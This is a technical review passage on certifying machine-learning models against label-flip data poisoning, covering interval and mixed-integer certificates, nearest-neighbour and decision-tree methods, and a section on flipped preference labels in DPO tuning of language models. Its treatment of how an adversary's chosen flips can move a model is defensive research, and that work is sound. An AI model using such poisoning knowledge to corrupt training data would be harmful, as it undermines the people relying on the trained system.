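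The experiment closest to the earlier benchmarks used MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 features without using labels. Sosnin and colleagues compared the results with the published curves for label smoothing and for Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models. The interval method beat smoothing only for small numbers of label flips and never beat the ensemble. According to the appendix, training lasted three epochs and each batch contained all 60,000 training images, so the certificate covered only three steps of gradient descent.

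The method did better at fine-tuning, where most of the network stays fixed. In one experiment on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units, leaving out the rarest disease, drusen. They then added drusen scans, whose labels were in doubt, and fine-tuned only the dense layer to tell healthy scans from abnormal ones. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them drusen. About 600 drusen labels per batch, or 20%, had to be open to change before the certified accuracy fell to that of the network before fine-tuning. (The appendix says new data made up 30% of each batch, which would make the share a third.) Flipping drusen labels at random lowered the accuracy significantly, but it stayed within the certified bounds.

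They also fine-tuned the dense layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Here the labels were numbers, and up to 300 in each batch of 10,000 could be wrong by a small amount. The bound on the network's error grew with the number of labels that could be wrong, and how fast it grew depended strongly on how far off those labels could be.

One calculation covers the whole test set, because the final intervals are the same for every test point. In most of the experiments, it adds little to the training time. A step went from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on MNIST and from 42 to 53 seconds on PilotNet, but training on the retinal scans took nearly ten times as long as ordinary training. Each value of k requires a new run, so finding a certified radius means repeating the training with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until certification fails.

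Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that the bounds become vacuous, meaning too wide to certify anything, within a few training iterations, especially with several classes. The one-weight example shows why this can happen, and Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. But the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mohgaonkar and colleagues measures certified accuracy, not how fast the intervals widen. In their ensemble experiments, the same interval bounds beat the vote bound with ten classes, which is evidence that the claim does not always hold. Regression allows longer runs. On a dataset of household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues made a full pass through some two million records in batches of 10,000, or about 200 steps.

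### Tighter enclosures at each step

The intervals in the one-weight example would stay exact if each step were a single optimisation problem in which w had the same value in both places. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method in this direction and describes three kinds of enclosure for the weights. Intervals need the least computation. A polytope, a region with flat sides, can record that two weights tend to rise together, but each step requires solving a set of convex optimisation problems. A mixed-integer description is the most precise but requires solving NP-hard problems. The paper reports that mixed-integer programming gives tighter bounds on the weights than interval arithmetic.

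Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz developed similar methods, FullCert and MIBP-CERT. Sosnin and colleagues say these cover only bounded changes that may affect every training example, not an adversary who can change a small number of examples. This matters for label flips, where the adversary is usually limited by the number of labels they can change.

All these methods are approximate as long as they simplify the set of possible weights between steps. Simplifying the set discards some information about which labels were wrong, and later steps cannot recover it.

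### Training as one integer program

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid the simplification by putting the labels, every training step and the final test into one program. Each training example has two binary variables, its label ỹᵢ and an indicator sᵢ that is 1 if the label may change:

yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ, with Σ sᵢ ≤ k

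If sᵢ = 0, both sides equal yᵢ, so the label is unchanged. If sᵢ = 1, the label can be 0 or 1. Every step that uses example i uses the same ỹᵢ, so the label can't change between epochs.

The weights after each step are variables too. The network's first operation multiplies them by the inputs, and later layers multiply them by the outputs of earlier layers, which are also variables, so the constraints contain products of two unknowns. Most units in the networks considered here are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The program gives each unit, for each example and each step, a binary variable a that is 1 if the unit is active. If u is the unit's input, known to lie between L and U, and z is its output, the constraints are

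u ≤ z ≤ u − L(1 − a) and 0 ≤ z ≤ Ua.

These constraints force z = u when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. The hinge loss has the same shape, so it is encoded the same way. The backward pass reuses the variables a, because a gradient passes through a unit only if the unit is active. Each update is then a linear equation linking the weights before and after the step. At the end, one binary variable per test point records the predicted class, and the solver searches for the labels that cause the most test errors.

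Because of the products, this is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, a harder type than LabelCert's linear one. The limits L and U can come from the interval method, which has to supply valid bounds for the exact program to be exact. (Two formulas in the paper contain slips. As printed, the derivative of the hinge loss is zero for every example of class 0, and the "test error" counts the correct predictions.)

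The answer is exact for one training run, with given starting weights, batch order, step sizes and number of steps. It doesn't cover other random seeds. Unlike LabelCert, it doesn't require infinite width or assume that training reaches an optimum. Other optimisers such as Adam would fit into the same framework with more variables.

### The sizes solved so far

The program grows with every training step. Sosnin and colleagues ran one experiment on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, using 80 training examples in batches of 20 for four epochs, or 16 steps. A label-flip program of that size needs about 500 binary variables: 160 for the labels and their indicators, 320 for the hinge loss and 20 for the test predictions. A hidden layer of 128 units would add 43,520 more. All the published experiments use a single linear layer, so none of them tests the ReLU constraints.

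| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | two classes | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Halfmoons | two classes | 9, computed from 2 | 100 | 40 |
| Diabetes | regression | 10 | 320 | 89 |

Each run had a limit of one hour on eight processor threads. The label-flip test used Halfmoons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flips but ran out of time for six or more.

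Five flips among 100 labels is also close to what exhaustive retraining could handle. Sosnin and colleagues help the solver with a search that retrains many models at once on a graphics processor, and they note that it can try every combination of label flips when the budget is about four or less. With 100 labels, a budget of four allows roughly 4.1 million label vectors, and a budget of five allows 79 million. At one retraining per millisecond, 79 million would take 22 hours, but batched retraining of such a small model could be much faster. The experiment therefore shows that the program works, but not that it has a large advantage over exhaustive search.

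On the Diabetes dataset, the adversary could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and tried to maximise the training loss over the whole run. The worst labels made the loss oscillate instead of settling. Because the model was linear regression trained on squared error, sorting would give the exact maximum change in a single prediction. It doesn't work for the total loss, which is quadratic in the labels.

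In all of these settings, the interval methods certified 0% of the test predictions. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, and a single flip in a batch of 20 has far more weight than one in a batch of 60,000. Part of the gap also arises because the exact program gives a collective certificate, which counts the errors that one label vector can cause across the whole test set, while the interval method checks each test point separately, against the worst weights for that point.

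### What a solver proves when time runs out

While it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst label vector it has found and a proven upper limit, called the dual bound, on the damage that any allowed label vector could do. Both values are valid at every moment, and the answer is exact once they are equal.

Suppose a run with 40 test points stops after an hour. The worst label vector found so far causes 6 errors, and the dual bound is 11.4. Errors come in whole numbers, so no allowed label vector causes more than 11. Accuracy under the worst attack is therefore at least 29/40 (72.5%), and the attack already found limits it to at most 34/40 (85%). An analyst can report 72.5% as a sound certificate, as Sosnin and colleagues do with their lower bounds for six or more flips on Halfmoons.

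The solver may not need to close the gap to certify one prediction. Suppose the program minimises the score of the predicted class. The prediction is robust if the dual bound on that minimum is above zero, and it isn't robust if the solver finds a label vector that pushes the score below zero. The result is inconclusive only if the solver stops before either happens.

On Iris, with an adversary who could replace eight examples, narrower limits L and U made the dual bound improve faster but hardly affected the attacks that the solver found. The retraining search quickly found strong attacks, and combining it with the narrower limits greatly reduced the time needed to prove the exact answer. The limits on the final test scores matter most, because the looseness of all the earlier steps accumulates there. Tightening them separately for 20 test points would mean solving 40 optimisation problems,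 each nearly as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead solve two, for an artificial test point that may lie anywhere in a region containing all the real ones.

Since the program starts from limits that the interval method supplies, they argue that its bound is never weaker than the interval bound, even if the solver stops early. Stopping the solver early is therefore a reasonable compromise for small problems. For large ones, the solver may not improve on the interval bound in any practical time, in which case it uses more computation than the interval method for the same result.

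### Flipped preferences in language-model tuning

Developers often tune language models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses is a label flip. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

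Much of the work on flipped preferences measures robustness without proving it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons and flipped up to 30% of them at random. Against a model tuned by DPO on correct labels, ordinary DPO won 45.9% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The reweighted method won between 53.4% and 55.1% of the time. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also reports better accuracy and win rates for a loss function that models how likely each comparison is to be wrong. These results help with careless annotators, but they don't bound the effect of deliberately chosen flips.

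Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a worst-case bound for a simpler class of models, log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let vᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let β be the DPO parameter that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Flipping the comparison changes its gradient by βvᵢ, whatever the current weights are. The size of this change, sᵢ = β‖vᵢ‖, is therefore known before training and doesn't depend on which response won.

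Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest sᵢ and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are wrong. Let δ be the largest sᵢ that remains among the N − K comparisons kept. Up to K flips can then change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing comparisons also changes the gradient when no label is wrong, and Δ denotes the sum of the two effects. After T steps of size η, the weights differ from those that ordinary DPO would have learned from correct labels by at most

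Δ · (1 − (1 − ημ)ᵀ) / μ ≤ Δ/μ,

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

This bound accounts for the pull that interval arithmetic loses. For the one-weight model, where one flip changes the average gradient by 0.5 and the curvature is 1, the formula gives 0.25, 0.375, 0.438 and 0.469 for the first four steps, exactly matching the true gaps in the table. The bound requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction that training explores, which the proof ensures by assuming that the weights stay within a bounded region. Neural networks don't generally have such a loss, and the experiments with nonlinear policies are small and preliminary.

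The bound can also be very loose when μ is small, as the paper acknowledges. In an invented case with 10,000 comparisons, 100 features, β = 0.1, up to 100 flips and every vᵢ at the maximum length of 2, the flips alone contribute 100 × 0.2/9,900 ≈ 0.002 to Δ, and μ is at most 0.1² × ¼ × 4/100 = 0.0001. The bound would then allow the weights to move by 20 or more and the log-odds between two responses by 40, which is enough to reverse almost any preference. Adding a quadratic penalty to the loss increases the curvature but also moves the model further from what ordinary DPO would have learned. Even a tight bound would only limit the distance between two models, and proving that the model still prefers one particular response to another would take a further step.

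## Nearest neighbours and decision trees

Gradient descent uses the training labels at every step, so a wrong label early in training affects every later step. A nearest-neighbour classifier may use them only once, when it predicts the most common label among the K training examples whose features are most similar to the new example's. Which examples those are depends only on the features, so if K doesn't depend on the labels, certification only requires counting votes. A decision tree also takes a majority vote among similar training examples, but it uses the labels to determine which examples count as similar.

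### Counting the neighbours' votes

Suppose that the predicted class has n₁ votes among the K neighbours and the runner-up has n₂. As in partition aggregation, changing one vote narrows the gap by at most two. If a tie counts as a change, the true radius is

(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2, rounded down.

The formula is exact here because each vote is a single label, whereas changing a model's vote may take many flips.

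For example, a lender looks at the seven past borrowers most similar to an applicant, of whom five repaid and two defaulted. Flipping one "repaid" label leaves a majority of 4 to 3 for repayment, but flipping two reverses it. The radius is therefore 1, and the labels of other borrowers don't affect the prediction. The radius can never exceed (K − 1)/2, so with K = 1 a single wrong label can change any prediction. Withstanding 100 flips requires at least 201 neighbours, many of whom may not resemble the applicant.

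### When the labels also choose K

Developers usually choose K by cross-validation. They divide the training data into groups, predict the labels of each group from the other groups, and keep the value of K that gives the fewest errors. A label can then affect a prediction through the choice of K, even if it doesn't belong to any of the neighbours.

Suppose the candidates are K = 3 and K = 9. The applicant's three nearest neighbours repaid and the next six defaulted, so the vote is 3 to 0 for repayment with K = 3 and 6 to 3 for default with K = 9. The gap is three votes either way, so the radius would be 1 if K were fixed. But suppose cross-validation makes 10 errors with K = 3 and 11 with K = 9, and some distant borrower's label is predicted correctly only with K = 3. Flipping that label adds an error for K = 3 and removes one for K = 9. If no other cross-validation result changes, the classifier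 switches to K = 9 and predicts default, so the true radius is 0.

Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, find a set of values that K could take when up to n labels may be wrong. They bound the cross-validation error of each candidate from below and above, and keep every candidate whose lower bound is no higher than the smallest upper bound. If the error ranges for four candidates are 10–20%, 10–30%, 30–40% and 30–50%, they keep the first two. They certify the prediction if the same class wins by more than 2n votes for every remaining value of K.

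Like the box around a linear model, this method is approximate because it chooses the worst flips separately, in this case for each cross-validation prediction. It then allows n more flips in the final vote.

The published error bounds also seem to have a gap, because they allow for flips among an example's neighbours but not for a flip of the example's own label, which is what changed K for the loan applicant. If all the training labels are the same, K = 3 and n = 1, the published upper bound is zero errors, because one flipped neighbour can't outvote the other two. But flipping an example's label makes the classifier wrong on that example. The method could therefore discard a value of K that cross-validation would choose, and issue a false certificate. With groups of equal size, adding n to each upper bound and subtracting n from each lower bound would fix this, although it would leave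 more values of K to check.

The table gives the published results for label flips alone.

| Dataset | Examples | Flips allowed | Certified (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 52 | 1 | 33.3 | 0.2 |
| Student | 649 | 1 | 60.0 | 0.2 |
| German | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| Default | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2 | 2.2 |

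On the two smallest datasets, Li and colleagues also tried every possible flip. The true rates of robust predictions were 50.0% on Salary and 70.8% on Student, so the method missed a third of the robust predictions on Salary and about a seventh on Student. The exact check took 23 seconds per prediction on Student, so it is the better choice for a single flip. It isn't feasible for 10 flips among 1,000 labels, and the true rates for the four larger datasets are unknown.

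### A quick check followed by a search

A failed certificate is more informative when followed by a search for a harmful change. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) do this in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* for a different threat, in which an attacker has inserted up to n examples into the training data. They leave the labels unchanged and check whether removing any n examples would change the prediction.

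A certificate against removing training examples doesn't cover flipping the same number of labels. If seven examples vote 5 to 2, removing two of the majority leaves 3 to 2, but flipping their labels gives 3 to 4. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, removing a neighbour also brings the next-nearest example into the vote.

The quick check skips cross-validation. For each candidate K, it takes the K + n nearest examples, removes n that have the predicted label, and checks whether that label still wins. If the predicted label is the same for every candidate K and still wins each time, the prediction is robust.

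If the check fails, the search begins. For each K, it computes the smallest number of nearby examples whose removal would change the vote, and considers only removals that include at least that many nearby examples. It then repeats cross-validation for each such removal, recomputing only the results that the removal could affect. The search ends when it finds a harmful removal, has tried them all, or reaches 30 minutes. On Iris, with 135 training examples and two removals, this gave the same answers as trying every removal, but took 5 seconds per prediction instead of 3,086.

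The next table compares the combined method with an approximate method that the same researchers published in 2022. HAR contains smartphone recordings of people's movements, and Letter contains printed letters. All rates are percentages of test predictions.

| Dataset | Removals allowed | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, combined | Proved fragile | Undecided | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
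| Iris | 3 | 73.3 | 86.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 120 |
| Digits | 16 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 19 |
| HAR | 97 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 21 |
| Letter | 190 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 4 |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 558 |

On datasets other than Iris, the search added almost no certificates, but it was useful because it showed that nearly all the uncertified predictions were fragile. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method had already certified every robust prediction, but nobody could have known this without the search.

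Jia and colleagues presented an earlier certificate in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020). According to Li and colleagues, it requires the user to supply K, so it is unsound for a classifier that chooses K from the data. In their tests, it also certified nothing on four of the six datasets.

The same combination should work for label flips. At each K, the vote gap determines how many neighbours' labels must change, and the search could start from that number.

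### How a flip can move a split

A decision tree classifies an example with a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether a test score is at most 3. Each question splits the training data into two groups. After the last question, the example reaches a leaf, and the tree predicts the most common label among the training examples in that leaf.

The learning algorithm chooses the questions one at a time, picking the split that best separates the labels. For two classes, it usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. This is 0 if all the labels agree and ½ if they are evenly divided. The algorithm multiplies each group's impurity by its size, adds the results for the two groups, and picks the split with the lowest total. Flipping a single label can therefore change the votes in a leaf, or change the question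 and send different examples to that leaf.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduces Antidote, a certificate for trees that covers the removal of training examples. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a program once on a description of many inputs. Here the description is one dataset plus the number of examples that may be missing from it. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends the method to label flips and added examples.

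For flips, suppose that c of the N examples in a group have a certain label and that up to l labels may be wrong. The share with that label then lies between

(c − l)/N and (c + l)/N,

cut off at 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic turns these shares into a range for the impurity and then for the cost of each split. The method keeps every split whose lowest cost is no higher than the smallest of the highest costs, which is also how Li and colleagues select values of K. It then collects the labels that could win in the test point's leaf under each remaining split. If there is only one, the prediction is robust.

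### Six examples and one flip

Suppose six training examples have scores from 1 to 6. The first three have negative labels and the last three positive, but one label may be wrong. The tree may split only once, and the test point has a score of 6. With the given labels, the best split is between 3 and 4, so the tree predicts a positive label.

The left group of this split has three negative labels. With at most one flip, its share of positive labels lies between 0 and ⅓, and its share of negative labels between ⅔ and 1. For each class, the method multiplies the share by one minus the share, which gives a range from 0 to ⅓. The impurity is the sum over both classes, so it ranges from 0 to ⅔, or from 0 to 2 when weighted by the group's three labels. The right group has the same range, so the total for the split ranges from 0 to 4.

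| Split between scores | Cost with the given labels | True range with one flip | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 5 and 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 6.8 |
| 2 and 3, or 4 and 5 | 1.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 to 1.33 | 0 to 4 |

The smallest upper limit is 4, so the method keeps all five splits. The split between 5 and 6 leaves only one training example in the test point's leaf, and that example's label may be wrong. The method therefore can't rule out either class, so it can't certify the prediction. But trying the six flips by hand shows that the prediction is always positive.

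The problem arises partly because the cost ranges are too wide. The calculation treats a share and one minus that share as independent, and it allows a flip in both groups at once. The true ranges would rule out the outer splits, because those splits cost at least 1.6 and the middle split costs at most 1.33.

Even the true ranges wouldn't be enough to rule out a tie. The split between 4 and 5 becomes the best one only if the fourth label flips, and the two examples left in the test point's leaf are then both positive. The method doesn't track which flip made this split the best, so it allows another flip in the leaf, which could create a tie.

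More data helps a great deal. With 100 copies of each example and still one flip, the middle split's range is again 0 to 4, but every other split's range starts at 148 or higher, so the method keeps only the middle split. At least 299 of the 300 labels in the test point's leaf are positive, so the method certifies the prediction.

### Deeper trees

For deeper trees, Antidote repeats the calculation along the path that the test point takes. If several splits could be best, the test point's group could be any of several sets of examples. Merging these into one description saves memory but can lose a lot of precision. In an illustration from Drews and colleagues, nine examples with at most one missing can split in two ways, and merging the results gives the same nine examples with up to five missing. The alternative is to track each possibility separately, but the number of possibilities grows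 with every level of the tree.

Drews and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 test images from a black-and-white version of MNIST 1/7, using trees of depth 3 and allowing 64 removals, or about 0.5% of the training data. Separate tracking certified 52 images and took 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory on average, while merging certified 15 and took 0.7 seconds and 150 MB. The average time for separate tracking rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. Greyscale pixels allow many more questions, and at depth 3 every greyscale test ran out of time even with 0.05% of the examples removed.

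A deeper tree isn't always less robust, though. On Iris, a tree of depth 1 has a leaf divided evenly between two kinds of flower, so removing one training example can change every prediction at that leaf. A second split separates the two kinds and makes those predictions more stable.

### Certified rates for label flips

Meyer and colleagues tracked the possibilities separately. They used trees of depth 2 for the Adult Income data and depth 1 for COMPAS and a survey of drug use, because deeper trees were at most one percentage point more accurate. The table gives the percentage of test predictions they certified.

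| Share of training labels flipped | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption (1,262 examples) | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS (4,629) | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income (32,561) | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory | out of memory |

The memory limit was 96 GB. The sudden drop for Drug Consumption probably occurs because a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves, so most test points depend on the same vote and lose their certificates together.

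For least squares on COMPAS, the exact method of Meyer and colleagues found 72.8% of predictions robust at 1%, compared with 3.0% certified for trees here. Trees may well be more fragile on this dataset. Even the best first question separates the labels poorly, so others are nearly as good and a few flips can change which one is chosen. But the tree figure is only a lower bound, and loose intervals could also explain the difference.

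Certifying against label flips directly gives better results than treating each flip as a removal plus an addition. On COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues certified 71.5% of predictions against flips of 0.1% of the labels, but only about half when 0.1% of the examples could be missing and another 0.1% could be fake.

The certified rates also differ between groups of people. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels flipped, Meyer and colleagues certified 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. Under least squares, however, predictions for Black defendants were more robust at low error rates, so the ranking depends on the learning method as well as the data.

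To check whether loose bounds explained the gap, Meyer and colleagues retrained trees on randomly altered data and looked for changed predictions. They found more changed predictions for Black people than for White people, which suggests that at least part of the gap is real. But many predictions had neither a certificate nor a known change to the data that altered them, and they recommend developing a more directed search for such changes.
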